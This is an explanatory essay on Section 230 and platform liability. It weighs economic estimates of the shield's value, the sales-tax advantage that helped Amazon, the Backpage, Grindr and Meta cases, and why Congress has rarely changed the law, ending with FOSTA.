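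Oxera warned that these results should be treated as orders of magnitude because they depend on assumptions from many sources. The results also concern a simulated system with clear duties that companies could meet at low cost, which is closer to the copyright safe harbour than to Section 230. Oxera stressed that a good law should also enforce the rights of people harmed by illegal content.

NERA Economic Consulting produced much larger estimates for the Internet Association, a trade group whose members included Google and Facebook. The association's *Eliminating Internet Safe Harbors Hurts The U.S. Economy* (2017) summarises NERA's estimate that weaker safe harbours would cost the United States more than 425,000 jobs and $44 billion of GDP a year. The association also advertised a loss of 4.25 million jobs over ten years, but that is the yearly figure multiplied by ten, so it counts a job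 that stays lost for the whole decade ten times.

NERA surveyed consumers about only two services, search engines and cloud storage. It estimated that their revenue would fall by 10 per cent if search carried more advertisements and storage cost more. It then applied the same 10 per cent to the whole internet sector, including internet access, telephone calls, social media and online shops, although search and cloud services make up only 18 per cent of it. A survey can show how people react to a worse or more expensive service, but consumers do not know how much liability would worsen services or raise prices, so the estimate depends on the consultants' judgement of that.

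Other researchers have estimated what platforms are worth to their users. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The NTIA and Section 230* cites an experiment that paid people to deactivate their Facebook accounts. After a month without Facebook, participants wanted 14 per cent less money to stay off it, but the Center concluded that Facebook's value to users was still huge. That value counts in favour of Section 230 only to the extent that Facebook, or something as good, could not have existed without the law.

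### Small firms and large ones

Engine's evidence suggests that the shield protects start-ups, because legal bills of a few hundred thousand dollars can ruin them but barely affect Google. Engine also found that start-ups spend more per user on moderation than mid-sized services do, so a duty to catch every harmful post would burden them more.

Critics reply that the shield subsidises the largest companies, which host the most content and would otherwise face the most claims. It can do so and still matter more to small firms. Suppose a forum with $1 million in yearly revenue avoids one lawsuit a year and saves $200,000, while a platform with $100 billion in revenue avoids 5,000 and saves $1 billion. The platform saves 5,000 times as much, but its saving is 1 per cent of its revenue and the forum's is 20 per cent, so the forum is the one that might close without the shield.

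The subsidy can also distort competition between companies of similar size. CISAC, an international confederation of authors' and composers' societies, commissioned the economist Stan Liebowitz to study this in music. According to CISAC's *Economic Analysis of Safe Harbour Provisions*, he concluded that the copyright safe harbour gives YouTube an unfair advantage over Spotify and Apple Music. A musician who refuses to license a song to Spotify can keep it off the service. If the musician refuses YouTube, users may upload the song anyway, and the musician has to keep sending removal notices, which makes it harder to hold out for a better price.

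According to the Copyright Evidence Wiki's *Liebowitz (2018)*, Liebowitz cited payments per thousand plays of more than $12 from Apple Music, about $7.50 from Spotify and about $1.50 from YouTube. The safe harbour probably does not explain the whole gap, since subscriptions bring in more money per listener than the advertising that funded most of YouTube. But the bargaining problem is real, and here the shield helped Google's YouTube against Spotify, a much smaller company than Google.

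Frosio (2017) noted in *Reforming Intermediary Liability in the Platform Economy* that lawmakers introduced these exemptions to promote an emerging market, and that market conditions had since changed radically. A shield meant to help new firms survive is harder to defend once most of the financial benefit goes to companies that no longer need that help.

Economic theory gives no single answer to how much liability platforms should bear. Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier, in *Holding Platforms Liable* (2021), modelled a platform on which some sellers harm users. In their model, if those sellers can pay for the harm, making them liable is enough. If they cannot, the platform should bear some of the cost, because it then has a financial reason to find and remove them.

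Suppose a dishonest seller makes $6 on each sale, causes $10 of harm and has only $2 that a court could take. After paying the $2, the seller still makes $4 and keeps selling, while the victims bear the other $8. A platform that earns a $1 fee on the sale profits by allowing it. If the platform had to pay the $8, it would lose $7 on the sale and would spend money to keep the seller out.

Hua and Spier found that it may be best to hold a platform liable for only part of the remaining harm. The best share depends on how strongly platforms compete and on whether the victims are the platform's own customers or bystanders. Customers who expect harm will leave or pay less, which already gives the platform a reason to act. Bystanders, such as a person whom a stranger defames on a forum, cannot apply that pressure. Many people who post harmful content are anonymous or have no money, so by this reasoning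 some liability for the host would be better than none. This does not refute Engine's concern about the cost of defending against claims that should fail.

*Platform Liability and Innovation* (2021), by Doh-Shin Jeon, Yassine Lefouili and Leonardo Madio, studies a marketplace that sells both original products and copies. Making the marketplace liable leads it to remove more copies, so originals face less competition and more people find it worthwhile to create them. But buyers who liked the cheap copies may leave, which would give creators fewer customers. Liability tends to increase innovation when the reduced competition draws in many creators and few buyers leave, and to reduce it in the opposite case. *Lost in the Clouds*, by Lerner and Rafert, measured investment in the companies that benefited from weaker copyright, so it covers only part of this trade-off.

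### Sales tax and the rise of Amazon

Researchers have learned most from a sales tax rule that predates online shopping. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled in *Quill v. North Dakota*, a case about a mail-order seller of office supplies, that a state could not make a seller collect its sales tax unless the seller had a physical presence there. Buyers were supposed to pay the tax themselves, but few did, so online shops with no premises in a state could undercut local shops.

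Researchers could measure the rule's effect because sales tax rates vary from place to place and Amazon started collecting the tax in different states in different years. Baugh, Ben-David and Park (2018), in *Can Taxes Shape an Industry?*, tracked household purchases and found that households cut their spending at Amazon by about 9 per cent once it began collecting the tax in their state, and by much more on expensive items. Houde, Newberry and Seim (2017), in *Nexus Tax Laws and Economies of Density in E-Commerce*, used different data and similarly estimated that a customer who paid no tax spent 9.8 per cent more at Amazon than the same customer would at the average tax rate of 6.5 per cent.

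The same authors studied where Amazon put its warehouses, which counted as a physical presence. Until 2010, Amazon mostly chose states that were close to large markets but had low taxes or few people themselves. It opened two warehouses in Nevada near the Californian border, and one each in New Hampshire and Delaware, which have no sales tax. Goods travelled further, but most customers paid no sales tax. As Amazon's sales grew, being close to customers became worth more than the tax advantage, and it expanded into the populous states.

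| Year | Main warehouses | States with a facility | Average distance to the nearest warehouse (miles) | US households paying tax on Amazon orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 5 | 4 | 308 | 0% |
| 2005 | 9 | 6 | 269 | 2.7% |
| 2011 | 25 | 9 | 240 | 11.3% |
| 2014 | 57 | 17 | 127 | 69.2% |
| 2017 | 98 | 28 | 74 | 97.6% |

Amazon also bargained with states over when it would start to collect sales tax, which a small retailer could hardly have done. For example, it opened its first warehouse in Tennessee in 2011 but did not collect sales tax there until 2014.

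Houde and colleagues then simulated what Amazon would have done if it had had to collect tax everywhere. With nothing to gain by avoiding populous states, it would have built a more spread-out network, and at 2018 levels of demand its average shipping cost would have been 23 per cent lower. But its prices would have included tax, so it would have sold less and made less profit overall, and its customers would also have been worse off. Rival retailers and state governments would have gained more than Amazon and its customers lost, and Houde and colleagues estimated the old rule's net cost at about $5 billion. That figure depends partly on their assumption that each dollar of state revenue adds $1.64 to the economy.

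The tax advantage helped Amazon, but it explains only a small part of the company's growth. Houde and colleagues sorted online shops by whether they had to collect the tax. Between 2006 and 2016, household spending grew by an average of 10 per cent a year at online retailers without a network of premises, such as Overstock, and by 8 per cent on the websites of national chains such as Walmart, which had to collect tax almost everywhere. Spending at Amazon grew by 33 per cent a year, which multiplies sales about 17 times in a decade, while untaxed prices gave it a single gain of 9.8 per cent.

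Amazon's share of online retail spending rose from about 6 per cent to 31 per cent over those ten years. *Economies of Density in E-Commerce* (Houde, Newberry and Seim, 2018) also reports that a standard index of market concentration rose from 300 to 1,300 for online retail. The index adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and Amazon's 31 per cent would account for about 960 points. The paper attributes much of Amazon's strength to economies of scale in distribution, which reduced the average cost of shipping an order from $2 to $0.30 between 1999 and 2018. The tax rule limited those savings by keeping warehouses away from customers.

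State officials and shops with physical premises were campaigning to change the rule by 2008. They succeeded only in June 2018, when the Supreme Court overruled *Quill* in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*. Justice Kennedy called the old rule "a judicially created tax shelter", SCOTUSblog reported. States may now require online sellers above a minimum sales volume to collect the tax, wherever the sellers are based.

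Amazon had been collecting sales tax since 2017 in every state that charged it. The defendants in *Wayfair* were three much smaller online retailers that had relied on the shelter for longer than Amazon and lost it after Amazon no longer needed it.

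## How harms built up while platforms were protected

The money a liability shield saves a company is often money an injured person would have received. Nobody has added up those losses, and Section 230 covers every state, so researchers studying either harm or growth have no unprotected state for comparison. The evidence is a small number of well-documented cases, which critics of the shield use to explain how harm builds up.

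One explanation is that Section 230 usually ends a lawsuit before discovery, so no court sees what the company knew about the harm or what prevention would have cost. Legislators, who learn a good deal about industries from lawsuits, do not see it either. A company that will not have to pay, and whose records will stay private, has less reason to spend money on prevention, and the victims bear the loss.

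### Backpage and the records a court never saw

In 2010 Craigslist closed its adult section because of concerns about sex trafficking, and Backpage, a competing classified advertising website, expanded to take the business. Three young women sued Backpage in October 2014, saying that traffickers had sold them through its "Escorts" section from the age of 15. One estimated that she had been raped more than 1,000 times as a result, and another more than 900 times. The third woman's parents found her advertisements and demanded their removal, but the advertisements were still on the site a week later.

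The women claimed that Backpage had designed its site to help traffickers. The First Circuit's *Jane Doe No. 1 v. Backpage.com, LLC* lists the features they complained about. Backpage charged a posting fee only for adult advertisements. It accepted anonymous payment, did not verify phone numbers, and stripped photographs of the data showing when and where they were taken. Its filter rejected "barely legal" but accepted "brly legal", and an advertiser who entered an age under 18 could then enter a different one. Backpage also allegedly removed police sting advertisements and posts from groups that help victims.

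A trial judge dismissed the suit in 2015, and the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, upheld the dismissal on 14 March 2016. The women had asked for discovery into whether Backpage screened advertisements in good faith. The judges refused because the dismissal rested on the publisher-or-speaker rule, which has no good-faith test. They held that decisions about how a site accepts and displays posts are publishing decisions, whatever the motive. They accepted that the women had made "a persuasive case" that Backpage had tailored its site to make trafficking easier, but wrote that "the remedy is through legislation, not through litigation". When the women asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, their *Reply Brief of Petitioners* (2016) argued that the ruling protected even companies that intentionally took part in child trafficking, and quoted Backpage's answer: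 "that is precisely what the statute does". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2017.

By then a Senate subcommittee had used its subpoena power to get the kind of records the women could not get through discovery. This was slow. Its staff were already recommending in November 2015 that the Senate enforce a subpoena against Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, but the subcommittee did not publish its report until January 2017. According to NCMEC's *Backpage Update*, the report found that Backpage had knowingly concealed crimes by editing advertisements and had been slow to act on reports that children were for sale on the site. NCMEC, the national clearinghouse for reports of missing and exploited children, also learned that Backpage had deliberately under-reported suspected child trafficking to it.

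Backpage closed its adult section to American users within hours of the report's publication, blaming "unconstitutional government censorship". Ferrer and other senior staff invoked their right not to incriminate themselves when senators questioned them, according to the Office of Senator Claire McCaskill's *They did not turn away ads selling children*.

The finding about edited advertisements could have mattered in court, because a company that helps write an illegal advertisement may lose Section 230 protection. Groups supporting the women raised this argument on appeal, but the judges would not consider it because the women had given it up in the trial court. Backpage's records might have persuaded the women to keep the argument. They might still have lost, because courts treat ordinary editing as part of publishing, and a judge would have had to decide whether removing the words that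 revealed a crime went further.

Backpage's incentives resembled those in Hua and Spier's model, in which a platform earns a fee on a harmful sale and pays for none of the damage. But Craigslist had the same legal protection and closed its adult section anyway. The shield removed one cost of tolerating trafficking without forcing any company to tolerate it, and the business went to the company that was more willing to accept it.

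### A hundred reports to Grindr

In October 2016 Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend began posting fake profiles of him on Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men. The profiles invited strangers to Herrick's home and workplace for sex, and the former boyfriend told some of them to expect Herrick to resist as part of a fantasy. In *Herrick v. Grindr, LLC*, Judge Valerie Caproni (2018) summarised Herrick's allegation that about 1,100 men had responded by the end of March 2017, roughly six a day. Herrick also alleged that he and others had reported the profiles to Grindr about 100 times and received only automated replies.

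Herrick sued on 27 January 2017, and a New York state court ordered Grindr the same day to disable the fake profiles. Grindr moved the case to federal court, where Judge Caproni declined on 22 February to extend the order. She thought that Section 230 probably barred Herrick's claims about Grindr's failure to remove the profiles, and that his other claims were unlikely to succeed. By Herrick's account, men were still responding to the profiles more than a month later.

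Herrick then argued that Grindr was a defective product. He said it lacked common software for detecting duplicate photographs, and that similar apps could remove offensive material within 24 hours and were better at keeping banned users out. Caproni dismissed the case in January 2018, and the Second Circuit upheld her decision in *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019). The judges reasoned that the missing features mattered only because they would have made it harder for the former boyfriend to post or easier for Grindr to remove his posts. The US Supreme Court refused to hear Herrick's appeal that October in *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019), ending the case three years after the first fake profile.

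Because the case never reached discovery, nobody outside Grindr learned why so many reports had led to so little action, or what a better system would have cost. Courthouse News (2019) reported that Herrick's lawyer also wanted to investigate whether the app's location feature had directed men to Herrick. That was a weaker reason for discovery, because Herrick had deactivated his account in 2015 and his lawyers had agreed at an earlier hearing that the men learned his location from messages his former boyfriend sent.

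### What Meta's researchers found, and when others learned of it

Lawsuits over social media and teenagers did reach discovery, which produced a great deal of evidence. Much of what follows comes from the *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a court filing by lawyers for school districts that are suing Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and three other companies. The lawyers selected from Meta's internal documents to make the strongest case against the company.

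In the summer of 2017 an intern at Facebook surveyed 1,300 users for a research note titled "Have we made people addicted to Facebook?" and estimated that nearly 200,000 people could be called addicted. A 2018 survey of 20,000 American users found severe "problematic use" in 3.1 per cent and mild problematic use in 55 per cent. The term roughly meant frequent loss of control together with harm to sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. Meta published 3.1 per cent as an upper limit on problematic use, leaving out the mild cases. A 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries, with revised questions, put problematic use at 12.5 per cent.

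The company also surveyed teenagers in 2019, and one in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Among teenagers who had felt unattractive, 41 per cent said the feeling had started on Instagram, as did 10 per cent of those who had felt sad or depressed. Around that time, a senior Instagram researcher proposed that the company tell users how the product affected them and give them more control over it. Meta did not do so, according to the filing.

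In late 2019, Meta designed Project Mercury, an experiment to test cause and effect more directly by randomly asking some people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month. In a pilot, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project, saying that press coverage of the company had influenced participants' answers. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) quotes a spokesman as saying the method was flawed. The objection has some merit, because participants knew whether they had stopped using Facebook and may have expected to feel better. But a company that wanted to know the answer could have improved the study, and Meta's own staff had called the design much better than outside research.

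In December 2020 senators asked Facebook in writing whether it could determine if heavier use among teenage girls was correlated with more signs of depression, and asked the same about anxiety. The company answered "No" to both questions. The school districts call this a lie. The answers may have been literally true, because the Mercury pilot, as the districts describe it, was not a study of teenage girls, and a teenager's belief that Instagram made her anxious is not a measured correlation. But the answers left senators unaware of research that bore directly on their questions.

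In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave internal documents, including the 2019 surveys of teenagers, to Congress and the press. Meta released the slides with annotations that played down their conclusions, and some of the researchers who wrote the slides objected privately. The head of Instagram told Congress the same year that he did not believe research suggested its products were addictive.

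The leak made litigation easier. A complaint must contain specific facts before discovery can begin, and people outside a company seldom have them. According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026), eight state attorneys general led an investigation that followed the 2021 press reports, and 29 states sued Meta together in federal court in 2023. In October 2024 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled that Section 230 limited the states' claims about harmful design to features that alter a user's appearance, features that concern time limits, and Instagram's support for multiple accounts. Claims that Meta had misled the public also went forward.

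Discovery went ahead because part of the case survived. Bloomberg Law's *'Massive Legal Siege' Against Social Media Companies Looms* (2025) described millions of pages of internal documents after more than three years of litigation against Meta and its rivals. Discovery gives documents to the other side, but the public may have to wait to see them. Meta opposed unsealing the documents behind the November 2025 filing. In June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quoted several of them and refused to seal the material it cited merely because a company called it confidential.

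The documents suggest how incentives to prevent harm worked at Meta. Almost all of the company's revenue comes from advertising, which depends on how much people use its apps. One data scientist warned that pushing people to open the apps more often gave Meta a reason to make the apps more addictive. According to Horwitz, the filing also alleges that Meta removed users' accounts only on their 17th attempt to traffic people for sex, which an internal document called "a very, very, very high strike threshold". Meta disputes the school districts' account and says it now removes accounts as soon as someone flags them for trafficking. Meta also had some incentives to prevent harm. According to a 2023 Instagram presentation, teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete the app.

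In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about one month of its 2025 revenue, to settle the claims of 47 states. It also agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, no push notifications during weekday school hours, better checks on users' ages and limits on displaying "like" counts.

| Harm | Early warning | First remedy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trafficking through Backpage | Craigslist closed its adult section in 2010 | Backpage closed its own in January 2017; Congress allowed more lawsuits in April 2018 | Seven to eight years |
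| Impersonation of Herrick on Grindr | About 100 reports from October 2016 | State court order in January 2017, which lapsed within four weeks | No lasting remedy from Grindr |
| Harm to teenagers on Facebook and Instagram | Internal research from 2017; leak in 2021 | Jury verdicts in March 2026; settlement with the states in August 2026 | Nine years from the first study, five from the leak |

Discovery may also discourage research, because a company that expects its studies to become evidence has a reason not to do them. When Project Mercury ended, one employee worried that if bad results leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies that kept quiet about what they knew. A legislature that relies on lawsuits to reveal internal research may therefore find less of it over time, unless it also requires companies to study the harm or gives outside researchers access to their data.

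### Whether the platforms caused the harm to teenagers

The settlement ended the trial in its second week, before a jury could decide whether Meta's products had damaged children's health. The scientific evidence is disputed. In 2023 a committee of the U.S. National Academies of Sciences concluded that published research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population as a whole. That conclusion does not rule out serious harm to some teenagers, including heavy users.

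Meta's internal surveys cannot establish whether its platforms harmed users, because they record what people believed had caused their feelings. Four in five teenagers also did not say that Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Another internal document linked heavy Facebook use to lower happiness, but unhappiness may also lead people to use Facebook more. Project Mercury's random assignment would have addressed that problem, so the project's cancellation matters more than any single survey result.

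Meta argued in court that it could not have lied when it denied that its products were addictive, because social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and the science is at best uncertain. Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals lists it. The judge replied that the American manual dates from 2013, and that its publisher, the American Psychiatric Association, has since defined social media addiction. She also thought that a reasonable person would take Meta's denials to be about whether the apps encourage compulsive use, not about a diagnosis. She left that dispute to a jury.

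### What the shield's defenders say it protected

In *Big Win For Free Speech Online In Backpage Lawsuit*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who has followed Section 230 cases for many years, welcomed the First Circuit's decision because the plaintiffs were so sympathetic. He pointed out that courts often look for a way to help such victims, and that few future plaintiffs would have a stronger case or more distinguished supporters, so if the shield held against them, it would hold for other websites.

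Defenders and critics of Section 230 disagree mainly about product design. Goldman objects in *Important Section 230 Ruling from the Second Circuit* that Herrick called Grindr a defective product to get around an obvious immunity. Almost any failure to remove a post can be described as a missing safety feature, so a rule that allowed every such claim would leave little of Section 230. Critics answer that Backpage's own choices, such as stripping data from photographs, differ from anything an advertiser wrote. Both points are sound, and a court that wants to respect them has to ask whether a feature does harm regardless of what users post.

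Techdirt's *Section 230 Holds On As Grindr Gets To Use It* called Herrick's situation awful but predicted that a ruling against Grindr would lead to fewer online services and more censorship. When two juries found against Meta in March 2026, Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand* called Meta a terrible company but warned against celebrating. Jeff Kosseff, who wrote the Section 230 history *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet*, has similarly argued that American services built on users' posts could not have developed in the same way without the law.

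The best evidence for the prediction that liability would lead to censorship comes from copyright, where services face liability after notice and receive many doubtful removal requests. Impersonation would probably be easier to handle than copyright or libel, because a victim can prove his identity by showing identification. But someone like Herrick's former boyfriend could report a genuine profile as fake, and an app that feared a lawsuit might delete it.

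Defenders also say the shield makes moderation possible by preventing a repeat of the Prodigy ruling. Backpage complicates this argument. It filtered some words and removed some posts, but the shield also protected the site when, according to the complaint, it removed posts by the police and victims' groups.

Free-speech groups make similar objections to new duties to protect children. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) quoted Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who expected the House's online safety bill to push services into collecting identity documents or face scans to identify teenage users. The law professor Mary Graw Leary, by contrast, objected that the bill would free companies from a duty to prevent harms they knew about from "their own internal documents."

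### What would have happened without it

Removing Section 230 would not have let every plaintiff win. The women who sued Backpage also brought a claim under a Massachusetts consumer protection law, saying the company had deceived NCMEC and the police and so delayed scrutiny that might have protected them. The First Circuit rejected that claim without relying on Section 230, because the link between the deception and their abuse was speculative. The Senate later confirmed that Backpage had under-reported to NCMEC, but that would not have established the link. The women's claims over the use of their photographs failed under state law and copyright law. Only the trafficking claims failed because of Section 230, and even there the judges noted that no published opinion had yet interpreted the trafficking law's phrase about taking part in a "venture".

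Herrick's claims that Grindr had misled him failed because he had closed his account before the harassment began, so nothing Grindr told him in 2011 had caused it. His strongest claim, that Grindr ignored repeated reports, would have faced the general rule in American tort law that a person has no duty to control someone else's actions unless the two have a special relationship. Courts have made exceptions, but no judge had to decide whether one applied to Grindr.

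The clearest harm from Section 230 is that Herrick lost the protection of a state court order, which Caproni declined to extend in part because of the shield. The shield also prevented the three women from winning compensation from Backpage, though a jury might have found against them anyway. It is harder to say whether the shield led to more trafficking. Backpage closed its adult section within hours of its records becoming public, so an earlier lawsuit with discovery might have closed it sooner. But traffickers could have moved to another site, as they apparently did when Craigslist closed its section.

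Meta itself probably did more than Section 230 to conceal its research. No law required the company to publish it, and before 2021 few outsiders knew enough to sue over it. Section 230 may have contributed by making such suits look hopeless, since regular lawsuits over platform design would have brought these records into discovery earlier. Section 230 did more to conceal the evidence in Backpage's case, because the women had already sued and asked for discovery.

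Some harm would have happened even without Section 230. Section 230 did not stop federal prosecutors from charging Backpage in April 2018. The First Amendment protects most posts that make a teenager feel inadequate, and AEI's *Federal Multidistrict Litigation and Social Media Addiction* reports that some of the theories in the cases against social media companies failed because of the First Amendment as well as Section 230. Meta also argued that a doctrine protecting people who petition the government shielded it from liability for some of its statements to government officials.

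Similar harm has occurred under weaker shields. In Britain, a host lost its protection if it knew about illegal material and left it up. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old there, died in 2017, and a coroner found in 2022 that online content had contributed to her death. The weaker shield did not prevent this, partly because much of the material that distresses teenagers is lawful. But the inquest heard evidence from a Meta executive without anyone having to sue the company first.

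The dispute over what causes the harm also affects how far the shield reaches. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, and a day later a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay a young woman $6 million, Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reported. Meta asked the Los Angeles judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's posts and not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. On that view, Section 230 covers her whole claim. Meta appealed in July, AP (2026) reported.

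## Why Congress has rarely changed Section 230

Congress could settle the disputes over how far Section 230 reaches by rewriting the law. In 30 years it has made one major change, the 2018 exception for sex trafficking, although Donald Trump and Joe Biden have both called for repeal. People who cite the 1990s as a warning for AI often have this record in mind, and they usually attribute it to lock-in.

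### What lock-in means

Political scientists study lock-in as path dependence. Paul Pierson, whose 2000 article is the standard account, borrowed its core idea, increasing returns, from economics. With some choices, each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more attractive. He illustrated this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black one. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red again rises from one half to two thirds. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, drawing a red one raises the chance only to 51 in 101. Early chance events therefore affect the outcome far more than later ones.

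Pierson listed conditions that produce this pattern: high set-up costs, skills people gain by using a system, benefits that grow as others join, and a shared expectation that the system will last. He thought politics was especially prone to it because the designers of political institutions often deliberately make them hard to change. But he did not claim that change becomes impossible.

A law can also last because most people are content with it, so its age alone doesn't prove lock-in. Lock-in requires that the law has become harder to change since its early years, and several features of Section 230 could have had that effect.

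### Many places to stop a bill

Congress can change a permanent law only by passing a new one, and a bill dies unless both chambers pass it in identical form before the two-year Congress ends.

Bills about online harm have often passed one chamber of Congress but not the other. For years, children's safety bills passed the Senate and died in the House, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, as part of a larger package, but the House never voted on it. A bill letting people sue over sexual deepfakes passed the Senate that month and again in January 2026. The House had still not taken it up by mid-November, according to Mollenkamp (2026) in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*.

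The choice of committee can matter as much as the number of supporters. In December 2025, Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced a bill to repeal Section 230. Its sponsors included Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee. But the Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, opposes full repeal.

These obstacles face every bill, so they cannot explain why Section 230 in particular has lasted.

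### Court rulings and the businesses built on them

The broad reading of Section 230 that began with *Zeran* now binds judges who doubt it. A three-judge panel normally has to follow its own court's precedents, so the Ninth Circuit judges who rejected the Rohingya suit against Meta could only criticize those precedents in separate opinions. The Supreme Court does not have to follow them, but it is slow to overturn settled readings of a statute because Congress can correct them. The judges in the Backpage case also told the plaintiffs to seek a remedy from Congress, and members of Congress who cannot agree on one can leave the question to the courts.

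Congress has also written references to Section 230 into other statutes, and removing them would be tedious but not difficult. The *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), the Durbin and Graham bill, needs ten sets of amendments to do so. Some of the references have substantive legal effects. One stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that Section 230 would have barred, and another protects the operators of a web domain for children. But about six of the ten mostly borrow a definition, such as that of an "interactive computer service", which the bill moves to another section.

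The companies and their users are a greater obstacle to change. Anyone who starts a review site or a marketplace today assumes, when choosing staff, prices and moderation rules, that users' posts will not bring lawsuits. When the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, Justice Kavanaugh cited warnings that a narrower reading could "crash the digital economy" and suggested that Congress was better placed to make the change. The Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. Users can defend such rules too. In January 2012 Wikipedia and many other sites went dark for a day to protest two copyright bills that they said would undermine the safe harbour, and congressional leaders shelved both bills within days.

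### Lobbying

Internet companies spend heavily on lobbying in Washington, but the effect on Section 230 is hard to measure. Senator Marsha Blackburn said at a hearing that Meta and Google employed one lobbyist for every six members of Congress in the first quarter of 2026, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress. That would be about 90 people, who also lobby on taxes, antitrust and AI. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor who testified at the hearing, argued that the companies fear discovery more than verdicts.

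In *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), published by Senator Dick Durbin's office, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal complained that Mark Zuckerberg and others had publicly supported reform for a decade while their lobbyists fought it. Zuckerberg did tell Congress in 2021 that large platforms should have to show they have systems for finding unlawful content. The proposal would have cost Meta little, because it already had such systems and many smaller rivals did not.

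The best evidence that lobbying matters comes from 2017. The Internet Association, the main trade group for large platforms, opposed the Senate's sex-trafficking bill until sponsors narrowed it that November, then endorsed it. The Senate passed the final version four months later. That timing suggests industry opposition can delay a bill, though the sponsors already had many votes. Lobbyists may have had little work to do on the repeal bills. Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3546*, a tracker of the Durbin and Graham bill, listed no company as lobbying on it, although disclosures arrive late and may be incomplete.

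### What the First Amendment leaves for Congress to do

Repealing Section 230 would not make platforms liable for everything on them. In *Smith v. California* (1959) the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even without knowing their contents, because sellers afraid of punishment would also stop stocking lawful books. A law holding websites strictly liable for users' posts would probably fail for the same reason. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Court said that platforms engage in protected expression when they select and arrange posts for their main feeds. Congress therefore has little power to make platforms carry posts they want to remove, as many Republicans want, or to make them remove lawful posts, as some Democrats want.

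Rules on product design or users' ages have better prospects. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. But lawmakers and courts disagree about how to separate design from speech. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told Roll Call that the government may pursue people who misuse a website but may not redesign the places where people speak.

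The First Amendment makes Section 230 harder to replace than to repeal. This is not a form of lock-in, because the amendment restricted Congress just as much in 1996.

### A rule copied into a trade agreement

In 2018 American negotiators put a version of Section 230 into the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in July 2020. Under Article 19.17, none of the three countries may treat an online service as the creator of other people's information when deciding who is liable for harm related to that information. In 2019 Democratic and Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the Trump administration to leave such language out while Congress was reconsidering Section 230. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also tried to remove it but failed.

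If Congress repealed Section 230, Canada or Mexico could claim that the United States had broken Article 19.17 of the USMCA. This is a weak obstacle to repeal. Under the American law that implements the agreement, federal statutes prevail over it, so a repeal would still take effect in the United States. A country can also meet the obligation through court decisions. The agreement allows exceptions to protect public morals, and under an annex the 2018 sex-trafficking law falls within that exception. Article 19.17 probably matters more to lobbyists, who can tell Congress that repeal would break a promise.

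### The amendment that passed

The Senate's investigation of Backpage persuaded many members of Congress that Section 230 was protecting a company that profited from child trafficking. Congress responded by passing the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. The House approved it by 388 votes to 25 in February 2018, and the Senate by 97 to 2 in March. Ron Wyden, who had helped write Section 230, and Rand Paul cast the two votes against it in the Senate.

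FOSTA lets trafficking victims sue a website when the conduct behind the claim violates the federal criminal ban on sex trafficking, and it lets states prosecute similar conduct. The phrase about taking part in a trafficking "venture" had troubled the judges in the Backpage case, and FOSTA defines it as knowingly assisting, supporting or facilitating the crime. The most disputed part creates a new federal crime of running a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, or 25 if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards sex trafficking. Because this crime covers prostitution as well as trafficking, it reaches websites that consenting adults use.

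Federal agents seized Backpage, the site that had inspired FOSTA, on 6 April 2018, five days before President Trump signed the law. Prosecutors relied mainly on older laws against money laundering and promoting prostitution across state lines, so the government did not need FOSTA to close the site.

By March 2021 the Justice Department had brought only one case under the new crime, according to a report that June by GAO, the congressional auditor. Prosecutors told GAO that the law was new and that they had succeeded with other charges. No victim had yet won damages under the new provision. GAO also found that the market for commercial sex had scattered after the Backpage seizure, partly to websites based abroad, which made it harder for investigators to collect evidence. GAO could not separate the effect of the seizure from that of the new law.

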